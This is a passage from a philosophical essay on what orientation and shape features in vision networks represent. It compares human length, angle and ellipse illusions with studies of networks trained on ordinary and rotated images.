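Success on that test would not show that the network has a feature for an ellipse's outline, because the ratio can be worked out from fragments. A tall ellipse has sharp bends at the top and bottom and gentle ones at the sides, and a wide ellipse has the reverse, so counting the sharp and gentle curves facing each way would give the ratio. Cutting up the ellipses, as Baker and colleagues did with their figures, and scattering the pieces without turning them would test for this. If the readout still gives the same ratio, it depends only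 on a collection of curve features.

The network must also use what the readout decodes. The researcher can check this by changing the activations along the readout's direction. If the output stays the same, then on Neander's and Millikan's theories, training has given the ratio no function, and therefore no content to test.

Transformers with high Configural Shape Scores are the most promising networks to search for shape features. DINOv2's training suits the worked example better than SigLIP's, because SigLIP trains on captions, and a caption such as "round table" would give the network information about the table's real shape. VGGT's training has a similar drawback, since it uses depth measurements, which also carry information about real dimensions.

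## Whether orientation-dependent illusions in human vision are errors

Rubner argues that a state can be wrong about its normal cause every time. The argument rests on experiments in which people misjudge figures, and some of their misjudgements change with the figure's orientation. Before we count these as errors, we need to know what produces them and whether an experiment can measure how a figure looks to someone.

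### How long a line looks

A vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Psychologists have studied this horizontal-vertical illusion since the 1850s, and its measured size depends on the method. Many used an L or an upside-down T, in which one line touches the other. Zhu and Ma (2017) instead showed isolated lines one after the other, asked which was longer, and estimated that the vertical line looks 9.2% longer. *Connectedness underlies the underestimation of the horizontal vertical illusion in L-shaped configurations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar figure of about 10% and finds that L-shaped figures make the illusion seem much smaller than it is.

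Six experiments in *Seeing big things* (Yang, Dixon and Proffitt, 1999) found that the illusion was at least twice as large for big objects as for photographs and line drawings. This weakens the suggestion that plain figures produce the illusion only because they are unusual things to look at.

Sloping lines also look longer than horizontal ones, but sources disagree about which slope looks longest. Rubner says it is about 30 degrees from horizontal, where a line looks 15% longer, compared with 13% for a vertical line. The experimental literature puts the maximum closer to vertical. Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2012), in *Misperception of aspect ratio in binocularly viewed surfaces*, cite four earlier studies that put it 20 to 30 degrees from vertical. Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015), in *Will understanding vision require a wholly empirical paradigm?*, also give about 30 degrees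 from vertical, with a slight dip in apparent length at vertical. Rubner probably measured the angle from the wrong axis. Zhu and Ma, however, report that lines looked longer the closer they were to vertical, with no dip.

This detail matters because it tests the simplest explanation of the illusion, which is that the visual system stretches everything vertically, as the researcher stretched the network's photographs. If vision stretched heights by a factor s, a line of length L at an angle θ to the horizontal would look as long as

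L√(cos²θ + s² sin²θ),

which is greatest when the line is vertical. A stretch that made vertical lines look 13% longer would make lines 30 degrees from vertical look only about 10% longer. Zhu and Ma's result is compatible with a stretch of this kind, but a dip at vertical is not.

### Intervals that recede along the ground

Howe and Purves's explanation starts from the ground stretching away from us. If a camera 1.6 m above flat ground points straight ahead, a point on the ground at distance d appears 1.6/d below the horizon, in units of the camera's focal length. Points 4 m and 5 m away therefore appear 0.40 and 0.32 below the horizon, and a 1 m plank lying between them, pointing away from the camera, covers a vertical interval of 0.08 in the image. A 0.32 m upright post 4 m away covers the same interval, because 0.32/4 = 0.08. A 0.32 m stick lying across the camera's line of sight at that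 distance also covers 0.08, but horizontally.

If 95 of every 100 vertical intervals of this size come from posts and 5 from planks, their average physical length is 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.354 m, about 11% longer than the stick. The proportions are invented, but they show that a few receding objects can produce a difference as large as the illusion. A visual system that judged each interval by the average length of its sources would see the post as 11% too long.

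Howe and Purves measured the real proportions using laser scans of natural scenes, which record the distance of every visible point. They took intervals of equal length in the image and compared the physical distances between their endpoints. The distances were shortest for horizontal intervals, rose to a maximum for intervals 20 to 30 degrees from vertical, and fell slightly towards vertical, presumably because exactly vertical intervals often come from tree trunks, walls and other upright things. This curve closely matches the curve for apparent length found in most experiments, including the slight dip at vertical.

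Zhu and Ma propose a simpler model, which assumes that lines in the world lie parallel to the ground more often than at any other inclination. They show that this alone would make near-vertical lines in the image come from longer physical lines. The model reproduces the trend only qualitatively, but it identifies one regularity that could produce the illusion, whereas the scans combine the effects of everything in the scene.

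Some older explanations do not involve scenes. One is that our field of view is wider than it is tall, so a vertical line takes up a larger share of it than a horizontal line does. This is supported by the finding that the illusion is smaller when people use one eye, which narrows the field. Another is that vertical eye movements take more effort. Hibbard and colleagues object that these facts about the body are stable and that vision readily adjusts to stable distortions, as it does when people wear prisms. An explanation therefore has to include a reason why vision leaves this bias uncorrected. Howe and Purves's account includes one, which is that the bias usually brings the estimate closer to the truth.

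### Ellipses with depth cues

If the illusion comes from an assumption about receding surfaces, it should change when people can see how a surface slants. Hibbard and colleagues first confirmed that the illusion affects shapes. They showed 14 observers 100 red dots for one second, scattered within an invisible rectangle, and asked whether the rectangle was taller or shorter than it was wide. On average, it looked square when its height-to-width ratio was 0.92. Eleven observers showed the usual bias, one showed the reverse and two showed neither. An earlier study of a much larger group had found a bias of only 1.58% for squares. Hibbard and colleagues attribute the difference to their own figures lacking a clear outline. If they are right, the shape that looks square depends on how well people can see its edges.

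In the second experiment, observers viewed an ellipse filled with 1,000 dots through goggles that gave each eye a different view, so that the ellipse appeared to lean towards or away from them by up to 60 degrees. The height stayed fixed, and observers changed the width with a mouse until the surface looked like a circular disc. They did this 30 times at each of 13 slants, in a lit room where they could see the monitor.

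Suppose vision wrongly treats a figure that faces us as leaning back. An ellipse that really leans forward by the right amount should then appear to face us, and at that slant observers should choose a perfectly round image. Hibbard and colleagues found no such slant. The roundest images that observers chose were usually for surfaces that faced them, and even those were clearly wider than they were tall. At a slant S, the image that looked like a circular disc had a ratio of about

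0.87 cos(0.66 S),

whereas the image of a real circle has a ratio of cos S. The value of 0.87 that Rubner uses is thus a constant in a formula fitted to the whole set of results, averaged over observers and two viewing distances. The table applies the formula to four slants.

| Slant | Image ratio of a real circle | Image ratio that looked circular | Physical ratio of the surface that looked circular |
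|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.34 |

Observers overestimated the height of surfaces that faced them and underestimated the height of steeply slanted ones. They accounted for only about two thirds of the slant, and a separate bias towards seeing things as tall remained at every slant. Hibbard and colleagues conclude that this bias does not come from how slanted the surface looks. They suggest that vision applies a rule of thumb about height that suits the statistics of natural scenes but ignores the particular surface's slant.

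Howe and Purves's account can still explain why such a rule might exist. But this finding counts against the stronger claim that vision works out the most likely source of each figure from all the available evidence. A system that did so would have dropped the assumption once the goggles showed that the disc faced the observer.

### Angles

Nundy and colleagues (2000) measured how people perceive angles. In one of several tasks, which Rubner describes, people rotated a separate line until it seemed to continue one of an angle's arms, so they didn't have to state a number of degrees. The researchers calculated the misperception from the difference between the line's chosen and correct positions. Rubner's figure of 33 degrees for a 30-degree angle comes from this task.

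Nundy and colleagues report that acute angles in general look too large, which a vertical stretch cannot explain. If vision stretched heights by 10%, a 30-degree angle with one horizontal arm would widen to about 32 degrees, but a 30-degree angle centred on the vertical would narrow to about 27. The illusion therefore seems to depend on how the two arms relate to each other, not only on their directions.

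Errors in judging angles also occur outside the laboratory. *The impact of surgeons' visual angle misperception on acetabular cup positioning accuracy* examined surgeons who fit the sockets of artificial hips. All of them misjudged angles, both in flat pictures and in three-dimensional simulations, and the sockets they fitted deviated from the angles they aimed for. Senior surgeons' results varied less than junior surgeons' results, but both groups missed by similar amounts, which suggests that long practice can leave a systematic bias in place. The study attributes the misjudgements partly to the position from which surgeons view a complicated bone, so it does not directly confirm the 3-degree error.

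### The El Greco fallacy

A sceptic could say that none of these experiments measures how a figure looks. The painter El Greco, after whom Hurley named her stretched world, gave his sitters long, narrow bodies. An eye defect that stretched everything he saw, which some people have wondered about, would not explain this, because it would have stretched the canvas as much as the sitter. To make the portrait look like the sitter, he would still have had to paint the sitter's true proportions. A uniform distortion affects the figure and the copy equally, so it cancels out.

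Anstis Lab's *El Greco* describes how the psychologist Stuart Anstis tested this with a volunteer who looked through a telescope that widened her view horizontally. Her copy of a square was exactly square, as the argument predicts, but when she drew a square from memory, she drew a tall rectangle. If the telescope made everything look 1.25 times as wide, a real square on the paper would look too wide to her, and only a figure 1.25 times as tall as it was wide would look square. The telescope distorted her view of the drawing but not her memory of a square, which she had formed before she looked through it.

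That difference disappeared over two days, as the squares she drew from memory gradually became perfectly square. Anstis Lab concludes that El Greco could have painted normal proportions even with such a defect, and that he stretched his figures for reasons of style. The experiment had only one volunteer, but its result agrees with what happens to people who wear prisms. Someone who had lived with a uniform stretch from birth would therefore probably show no sign of it in either kind of drawing.

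Having people compare lines of different orientations avoids part of the problem. If they matched a vertical line with another vertical line, the illusion would distort both equally and cancel out, as it did when the volunteer copied the square. When they match it with a horizontal line, they choose one about 9% too long, which shows that they perceive length differently in the two directions.

Such a comparison cannot show which direction people see correctly. They might see vertical lines as too long, horizontal lines as too short, or both. Durgin argues that the same is true of distance perception. No natural scale exists for measuring the experience directly, so the evidence only shows how perception differs between directions. Yang and colleagues, however, conclude that overestimation of verticals contributes more to the illusion than underestimation of horizontals. If Durgin's argument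 is right, that conclusion needs a third standard that we can assume people see accurately.

The ellipse experiment depends less on an outside standard, because a circle is as tall as it is wide in any unit. Observers also learned the word "circle" from real plates and wheels. If their vision had stretched all of these in the same way, they would have learned to call the stretched shape "circular" and would have chosen a true circle. They chose a wide ellipse instead, so part of their idea of a circle did not come from how circles look face-on. It may have come from handling round things, turning them or seeing them at a slant.

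The angle experiment avoids the fallacy in another way. The test line and the arm it should continue have the same direction, so any misperception of that direction alone would cancel out. The remaining gap must arise because the other arm of the angle changes how the first one looks. But we can infer a perceived angle of 33 degrees from that gap only if we assume that people see the separate test line accurately.

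### What the percept could be wrong about

Rubner counts the percept of a circle as wrong about its normal cause, an ellipse of ratio 0.87. But according to Hibbard and colleagues' formula, the two biases cancel at a slant of about 38 degrees, so a real circle at that slant looks circular. We often see plates and coins at such slants, so circles may well be positively correlated with the percept, which Rubner's definition does not allow.

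Rubner could reply that this percept is of a circle facing the observer, and that a circle in that position does not produce it. This reply assumes that vision combines shape and slant in one state. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since the bias in shape did not match any plausible bias in slant.

Purves and colleagues would reject Rubner's reading for a more basic reason, even though Rubner relies on Howe and Purves's work. They argue that an image cannot specify the length of its source, because a short line nearby and a long one far away can project the same image. On their theory, evolution and learning link percepts to image patterns by trial and error, according to how useful the resulting behaviour is. They hold that vision never estimates physical lengths and that percepts always differ from what a ruler measures. If they are right, the percept of a circle may not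 represent a ratio at all, and the fourth answer about the stretched network, that the feature refers to nothing definite, would apply to people too.

Purves and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they say that percepts are not correlated with the actual lengths of lines. A 20 cm line at arm's length looks longer than a 10 cm line beside it at any orientation. Orientation changes perceived length by only 10 to 15%, so the correlation with actual length remains strong. A state can also represent length even if it evolved only because it was useful, as defenders of teleosemantics have long argued.

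Another way to deny the error is to say that the same length or angle can look different ways, each of them accurate. In *Space Perception, Visual Dissonance, and the Fate of Standard Representationalism*, Masrour starts with an example. If you hold up two fingers in a V and tip your hand until they point away from you, the angle between them stays the same but probably looks different. Masrour argues that vision systematically produces conflicting looks of this kind even in ideal conditions, and cites an experiment by John Foley (1972) in which observers arranged points of light in the dark to form two angles, facing different ways, that should each have looked like a right angle. Neither was a right angle, and the two were not equal.

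If both looks come from vision working as it should, a theory that ties content to normal working gives little reason to call one accurate and the other mistaken. Masrour compares this case to two people whose colour experiences are swapped, so that one sees ripe tomatoes the way the other sees cucumbers. On some theories, both see the tomatoes' colour correctly. Similarly, a 10 cm rod could look different lying flat than standing upright, and both looks could be accurate. The observer would be wrong only if they judged that the rod had changed length.

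This works fairly well for one rod that someone turns. It works less well for two rods in view at once, because the observer then seems to see that one is longer, although they are the same length. The ellipse raises the same problem, because its height and width look equal in a single experience. Masrour could say that people only judge the height and width to be equal and don't see them as equal, but then the experiments would measure judgement and would no longer support the claim that vision produces conflicting looks.

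Masrour considers whether people see the angles alike and err only in reporting them. The experiments have not excluded this, though Masrour thinks there are theoretical reasons to doubt it. Recent work makes it harder to dismiss. *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events* describes a study by Yousif, Forrence and colleagues that found similar angular biases in a motor task with no visual input. People with larger biases in a visual task also had larger ones in the motor task. The review's explanation is that our representation of space is itself compressed along oblique directions. These biases concern where people locate things and may have a different source from the illusions of length, but they show that a bias in a visual task need not originate in vision.

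Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, question the assumption that vision builds one consistent picture of the world. They propose that vision estimates each property separately, using whatever information is best for that property, and that the estimates need not agree. For example, after someone stares at a waterfall, a nearby rock seems to drift upwards for many seconds without seeming to get any higher, because vision estimates motion and position separately. Hibbard and colleagues' results fit this proposal, because their observers' judgements of shape did not match any consistent set of judgements about slant.

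The proposal removes some apparent errors. In a well-known picture of a checkerboard partly in shadow, two squares look different although they are printed in equally dark ink. Smeets and Brenner point out that people are judging the paint on the depicted board, while the measurement is of the ink. Both can be right. But the rock is not moving, so one of the answers in that case is false, however well it fits the information it is based on. The ellipse is more like the rock than the checkerboard. Hibbard and colleagues asked observers whether the surface was as tall as it was wide. The observers understood the question in the ordinary way, and for a surface with a ratio of 0.87 the correct answer is no.

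## What networks trained on ordinary and rotated images do with orientation

The human experiments compare orientations in people who have all lived among upright trees and level floors. Researchers can't raise a person on tilted photographs, but they have trained networks on them. For some distortions, we can prove what will happen without training a network, because the distortion does not affect the network's internal states.

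### A quarter turn leaves no trace

Suppose a researcher trains one network on ordinary square photographs and a second on the same photographs rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. If x is a photograph, g(x) is its rotated version. According to the symmetry argument, the second network has the same internal states for g(x) as the first has for x.

Consider a unit in the first layer, whose weighted sum of the pixel values is the dot product w · x. Turning a photograph moves each pixel value to a new place without changing it. If we move the unit's weights in the same way, then

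g(w) · g(x) = w · x,

because both sums contain the same products in a different order. The unit's activation is the same as before, and so are all the activations in later layers.

Training preserves this match. The simplest training rule, gradient descent, changes the unit's weights from w to w − ηδx, where η is a small step size and δ is the rate at which the error changes with the unit's summed input. The second network has the same activations and the same labels, so δ is the same too. Its weights change from g(w) to

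g(w) − ηδg(x) = g(w − ηδx).

After one training step, the second network's weights are still the first network's weights turned by g, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) proves the result this way for networks whose first layer connects every unit to every input.

In practice, the starting weights are random, so the second network will not start from a turned copy of the first network's weights. But each weight is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the turned copy is exactly as likely as the original. The two networks therefore differ only as much as two ordinary networks with different random starts. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that the distribution of possible outputs is the same. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected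 Nets?* (2020) compares the situation to two people who solve one problem in different coordinates and make the same predictions.

The first network receives an image of an upright tree trunk and the second receives the same image turned on its side, but their activations are the same, so nobody could tell from them which network was given the rotated photographs. If the first-layer weights were drawn as pictures, they would differ by a quarter turn. A person might notice this by knowing that the sky is usually above the ground, but the network has no way to acquire that knowledge of how photographs normally look. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about learning algorithms with this kind of symmetry, which cannot distinguish data that follow a rule from data that follow a rotated version of it.

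In this case, two features have the same normal cause and the same role inside their networks, but respond to different image patterns. This is the reverse of the case in which a researcher photographs specially built tall objects instead of stretching the pictures, where two identical networks had features with different normal causes. If internal states alone determine content, both features must refer to the same thing, so they cannot refer to an orientation in the pixel grid. A defender of the image-pattern answer can reply that content also depends on how a feature is connected to the pixels. That seems reasonable, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that the activations alone do not determine what the feature refers to.

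### Where the symmetry breaks down

In a convolutional network, the first layer applies small square filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the image. Rotating such a filter by a quarter turn gives another filter of the same size, so the argument still works. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) states the general condition, which is that the weights can be transformed along with the images in a way that leaves the error unchanged and preserves lengths and angles in the space of weights, as any rearrangement of the weights does.

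The network also has to treat the four sides of the image alike. Some layers sample only every second pixel, starting from the top left corner. On a grid with an even number of rows and columns, rotating the image by a quarter turn makes such a layer sample different parts of the picture. If the network has no asymmetric steps like this and the researcher crops the photographs symmetrically, the only remaining differences come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

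Most researchers use more elaborate training rules than plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common one, adjusts each weight's step size based on that weight's recent gradients. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) notes that Adam keeps the symmetry when the transformation only rearranges the inputs or flips their signs, a condition that quarter turns meet.

Other rotations can change what a network trained with Adam learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows this with small networks that learn to separate two classes of points in a plane. The best boundary between the classes was bent, and Adam found one much like it. When all the points were rotated by less than 6 degrees, Adam instead found a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent finds. These points were abstract data, not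 pictures, but turning a photograph by 45 degrees is similar in that each new pixel is a mixture of several old ones. The training rule alone could therefore leave a trace of the rotation in what the network learns.

Turning a photograph by 45 degrees pushes its corners outside the frame and blurs fine detail by mixing neighbouring pixels. A 3-by-3 filter turned by 45 degrees becomes a diamond that no longer fits its window, so no nine weights can reproduce it exactly.

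A stretch causes similar problems. A 3-by-3 filter stretched by 1.25 would have to be 3.75 pixels tall, and if the network's input has a fixed size, the researcher must also crop the top and bottom of each photograph. The training rule is less of an obstacle. Under gradient descent, a unit's weights are its starting weights plus multiples of the training photographs, so how training changes its response to a new photograph depends on the dot products between that photograph and the old ones. On a fine grid, each patch of a stretched photograph covers 1.25 times as many pixels, so these dot products grow by a factor of about 1.25. Raising the contrast of every photograph by 12% would have the same effect, so lowering the contrast of the stretched photographs to compensate would cancel it. A network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel would then show almost no trace of the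 stretch, if nothing had been cropped and its starting weights followed a bell curve. A convolutional network probably would show a trace, because of its filters.

The symmetry discussed so far is in how a network learns, but symmetry can also be built into the network itself, so that rotating the input always changes the output in a fixed way or not at all. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that gradient descent on such a network takes the same steps however each individual training example is oriented. Unlike an ordinary convolutional network, it therefore cannot learn that trees usually stand upright. The ordinary network trained on images rotated a quarter turn learns that trees in its images usually lie sideways.

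### Henderson and Serences's experiment

People are better at noticing a small tilt in a nearly vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one. Cats, octopuses and goldfish also show this bias, called the oblique effect. A common explanation is that vertical and horizontal edges are the most frequent in natural scenes, and that a visual system with limited resources works best when it devotes more of those resources to the most frequent edges. But the effect could also come from anatomy, and the two explanations are hard to separate in animals.

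Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, tested whether networks' orientation biases come from their training images. They made three versions of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs, rotated anticlockwise by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees. On each version, they trained four copies of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, from scratch.

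The researchers made sure that the three versions of the images differed only in rotation. All three had the same central crop and a circular mask that faded to grey towards the edge, since the straight borders of a photograph would have added edges of their own. The researchers also left out the random left-right flips usual in training, which would have turned leftward tilts into rightward ones. They confirmed with a bank of filters that vertical and horizontal edges were the most common in the upright version, and that the most common orientations in the other two had shifted by 22.5 and 45 degrees. For comparison, they tested a VGG-16 that others had trained on ordinary photographs and four untrained networks with random weights.

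Henderson and Serences made test images by rotating each photograph by a random amount, filtering out everything except edges close to one chosen orientation, and scrambling the positions of the remaining edges. They made four sets this way, each with 48 images for each of 180 orientations, one degree apart.

They then measured how well each layer's activations distinguished neighbouring orientations, using a quantity called Fisher information:

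I(θ) = Σᵢ fᵢ′(θ)² / vᵢ(θ).

Here fᵢ(θ) is the average activation of unit i for images of orientation θ, fᵢ′(θ) is the rate at which this average changes with orientation, and vᵢ(θ) is the variance of the unit's activation among images of the same orientation. A unit contributes a lot to the sum if its activation changes steeply with orientation and varies little for other reasons. For example, if a unit's average activation rises by 0.2 over 4 degrees (0.05 per degree) and its variance is 0.01, it contributes 0.05²/0.01 = 0.25.

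In the pretrained VGG-16, Fisher information was nearly the same for all orientations in the first layer. Peaks near vertical and horizontal appeared by the seventh layer and became more pronounced in deeper ones. The networks that Henderson and Serences trained on upright photographs gave similar results. In the networks trained on rotated photographs, the Fisher information curve had much the same shape but was shifted, so its peaks were again near the most common orientations in training. Relative to the rest of the curve, these peaks were about as high as those in the upright networks.

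The untrained networks had almost flat curves. Their deepest layers carried slightly more information near vertical and horizontal, perhaps because the pixel grid, the filters and the regions over which the network pools activations are all square. The trained network's bias in the deepest layer was more than five times as large.

Single units followed the same pattern. About 70% of the units in the pretrained VGG-16 had a bell-shaped response to orientation, with one preferred angle. In the middle and deep layers, unusually many of these units preferred vertical or horizontal, and the most narrowly tuned units mostly preferred these angles too. In the networks trained on rotated photographs, the most common preferred angles and the narrowest tuning shifted by 22.5 or 45 degrees.

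The peaks in the deeper layers were about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations, with a dip in between. This is because a unit narrowly tuned to vertical is most active at vertical, but a small tilt changes its activation most on the slopes of its tuning curve and hardly at all at the top. Human experiments generally find single peaks at vertical and horizontal, though they have tested fewer and more widely spaced angles. Henderson and Serences suggest that the networks may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely, which would make sense for a system that only has to name objects.

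The result is less certain for the early layers. When Henderson and Serences tested the VGG-16 trained by others with fine regular stripes instead of filtered photographs, many first-layer units responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal stripes. The gradual growth of the bias from layer to layer may therefore depend partly on the test images. *Orientation representations in convolutional neural networks are more discriminable around the cardinal* (Henderson and Serences, 2019), an earlier study of two other networks, found the same advantage for vertical and horizontal, along with a smaller peak at the diagonals in many layers.

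### How training produces the bias, and what the grid adds

The peaks were already strong after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, though they were as much as 15 degrees from vertical and horizontal. The overall bias was greatest at around 100,000 steps and then declined.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on limited resources. They analysed a very simple network that learns to reproduce its input, a task it could in principle do perfectly. Gradient descent first learned the components that varied most across the images, then the others. After any finite amount of training, the network is still more sensitive to the components it learned first. This would explain why a bias can be strong early on and then weaken as the network learns less common orientations.

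Benjamin and colleagues also trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. The networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal, but kept some of their extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. They traced the remaining bias to overlapping pooling, in which a network summarises overlapping square regions of a rectangular grid. Henderson and Serences used VGG-16, which pools regions that do not overlap, and this may be one reason why they saw a clearer shift.

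To rule out the grid, Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every pixel by 90 degrees around the colour wheel. A network trained on these photographs had its greatest sensitivity at correspondingly shifted hues. (A shift of 120 degrees would be even closer to the quarter turn of a photograph, because it only exchanges the red, green and blue values.)

In a network trained on upright photographs, the pixel grid and the training images both produce a bias toward vertical and horizontal. After training on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, the bias from the grid remains, but the bias from the images is toward the diagonals. A researcher who found both biases could infer that someone had rotated the photographs. The symmetry argument rules out this kind of trace for quarter turns. A quarter turn only exchanges vertical and horizontal, so a network trained on photographs rotated that way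 would have its peaks in the same places as an ordinary one.

*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports a similar link between precision and training in a different kind of model, one that learns to generate images as well as encode them. Its training images had mostly near-vertical and near-horizontal orientations, and it encoded those orientations most precisely. The precision for each orientation closely followed its frequency in training.

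### Precision and content

These experiments are good evidence that the precision of a network's orientation features follows the statistics of its training images, but they do not show what the features refer to. Suppose a unit in one of the 45-degree networks responds most strongly to edges leaning 45 degrees to the left in the pixel grid. In training, most such edges came from tree trunks, walls and other upright things. The unit stands for a 45-degree lean in the grid if it refers to the image pattern, or for being upright in the world if it refers to its normal cause.

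Fisher information is the same whether the network's features are interpreted as representing an edge's angle in the grid or its angle in the world. An edge that leans θ degrees to the left in the grid leaned θ − 45 degrees in the world, so switching between the two angles shifts the Fisher information curve sideways without changing its height. The frequencies of the orientations shift by the same amount. The network therefore appears specialised in diagonals when plotted against grid angles, but when plotted against world angles it appears specialised in vertical and horizontal edges, like a network trained on upright photographs.

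Suppose the researcher then gives this network an unrotated photograph of a tree trunk. The trunk is vertical in the image, but in training, edges at that angle came from things that leaned 45 degrees to the right. If the network's features refer to their normal causes, it now represents the upright trunk as leaning to the right. If they refer to image patterns, it correctly represents the trunk as vertical. The network is less precise at this angle, but that only means it is worse at telling a vertical edge from one that is a degree or two off. The lower precision doesn't show whether it represents the trunk as leaning.

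A unit's preferred angle doesn't show what the unit refers to either. Henderson and Serences describe the units by their preferred angles in the image, but subtracting 45 degrees from every label would describe the network's responses just as accurately. In the same way, "wide ellipse" and "circle" were equally good labels for the outline feature.

### Length and size illusions in object-recognition networks

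Illusions might offer better evidence than differences in precision, because an illusion is an error in a particular direction. But a network trained to name objects does not output lengths or angles, so researchers have to find a way to get an estimate from it.

Ward (2019), in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, tested VGG-19, a network others had trained on ImageNet, for visual illusions. The network processed an illusion figure and two plain test items. One item matched the relevant part of the figure exactly, and the other was longer or shorter. Ward compared activations in a late layer and counted the item more similar to the illusion as the network's choice. People did a similar task by eye. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks shorter if the arrowheads at its ends point outwards and longer if they point inwards. In the Ponzo illusion, the upper of two equal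 lines looks longer when both lie between converging lines like railway tracks.

| Figure | People's estimate | VGG-19's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, arrowheads pointing outwards | 16% too short | 37% too short |
| Müller-Lyer, arrowheads pointing inwards | 22% too long | 5% too short |
| Circle among large circles (Ebbinghaus) | 8% too small | 49% too large |
| Circle among small circles (Ebbinghaus) | 9% too large | 59% too large |
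| Upper line between converging lines (Ponzo) | 24% too long | no usable estimate |
| Vertical line compared with horizontal | 1% too long | no usable estimate |

Ward concludes that the network had the Müller-Lyer illusion but not the others. Its two Müller-Lyer estimates differed by 32 percentage points, close to the human difference of 38, although both were too short. InceptionV3, a more complex network, did not differ significantly from people on the Müller-Lyer figure.

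Ward acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. People can attend to the line and ignore the arrowheads, but the network's activations depend on the whole picture. The Ebbinghaus estimates may be so large because the surrounding circles made the whole display bigger than the test items, but this doesn't explain the Müller-Lyer results, where the arrowheads also made the display bigger and the estimates were too small.

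The vertical-horizontal result is the most relevant to orientation, but it is weak evidence. People in this experiment overestimated the vertical line by only 1%, far less than the 9 or 10% in experiments with isolated lines. The method hardly detects the illusion in people, so its failure to detect the illusion in a network is not surprising.

A network trained to report sizes avoids part of this problem, because its errors can be measured against correct values. Researchers trained a convolutional network to estimate the heights of objects in a simulated three-dimensional scene and then adapted it to line drawings. Its estimates for Müller-Lyer figures were substantially biased. However, the researchers did not compare the size of the bias with people's estimates, and the illusion depends on arrowheads rather than the orientation of the line.

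### Angles and tilt

The closest match to human errors so far involves angles. In *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019) trained a readout to recover the orientation of the line at each point in an image from the activations of VGG-16. They trained it on tens of thousands of drawings of crossed lines and tested it on two illusions. In the Zöllner illusion, short slanted strokes across straight lines make the lines look tilted. In the Hering illusion, two parallel lines look bowed because they cross a fan of radiating lines. The readout's errors on both were in the same direction as people's.

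People's errors on these figures are consistent with acute angles looking too wide, as in the experiments where a 30-degree angle looks like 33 degrees. Benjamin and colleagues also found that an early layer of VGG-16 was most sensitive to changes in small angles, which are the most common in natural scenes. They suggest that estimates shift away from common values because an ambiguous image is compatible with a wider range of uncommon values.

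This complicates the argument that human illusions reveal what vision represents. Nobody trained VGG-16 to estimate physical angles, and the readout learned only about angles in drawings. Errors like those people make can therefore arise without any estimate of the physical shapes that produced the image. People may still make such estimates, but the errors are weak evidence that they do.

The researchers also set the standard of correctness in this experiment. They trained the readout to report angles in the pixel grid, so an answer was wrong if it differed from the grid angle. Someone could train a readout on one of Henderson and Serences's 45-degree networks to report either the angle in the grid or the angle in the world before the image was rotated. The two angles differ by a constant, so the activations would support either readout equally well.

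In the tilt illusion, a patch of stripes looks tilted away from surrounding stripes whose orientation is slightly different. Zhang, Aguirre and Stocker (2024), in *Context-dependent efficient sensory coding underlying the tilt-illusion in human visual cortex*, studied the illusion in both people and networks. Ten people in a brain scanner each judged the orientation of a striped patch 1,200 times. The surround was either noise or stripes tilted 35 degrees to the left or right of vertical. The judgements and the activity in visual cortex became more precise for patches close in orientation to the surround. AlexNet and VGG-16 showed a comparable rise in precision. Neighbouring regions of natural images tend to have similar orientations, so it makes sense to represent orientations near that of the surround more precisely.

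Zhang and colleagues measured only precision in the networks, though. They did not train a readout to test whether its answers would tilt away from the surround. The networks therefore share a feature that, on this theory, causes the illusion in people, but the experiment does not show that they have the illusion.

### Readout tests on fifteen networks

A larger set of tests gives less encouraging results. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) provide images for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology and report results for nine of them in 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. Three of the nine are illusions of size. For each, the researchers trained simple readouts on scrambled figures, with the line or shape separated from whatever normally causes the illusion, and then tested the readouts on the intact illusion.

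The reported result for each network comes from the layer with the largest effect, which favours finding an illusion. Even so, most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, and results for the Ebbinghaus illusion were mixed. Most networks did show the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, but some estimates were about ten times the true size.

The full results raise doubts about the readouts, because most did not generalise from the scrambled figures to the intact ones, and some gave negative sizes. Biscione and colleagues suggest that the readouts may have been too simple or needed more training. A few results were more reasonable. In the middle layers of one large transformer, the Müller-Lyer estimates erred in the same directions as people's, and by plausible amounts. In the late layers of one convolutional network, the Ebbinghaus estimates differed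 clearly between the two figures, but in the opposite direction to people's.

These failures are a reason for caution when using a readout to discover what a feature refers to. A readout can be wrong because the network's features misrepresent the figure, or because the readout was not trained on activations of that kind. A negative size estimate clearly points to the second explanation, but an error of 10% could come from either. The collection includes images for the tilt illusion, which Biscione and colleagues did not test, but none for the vertical-horizontal illusion.

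### Asking vision-language models

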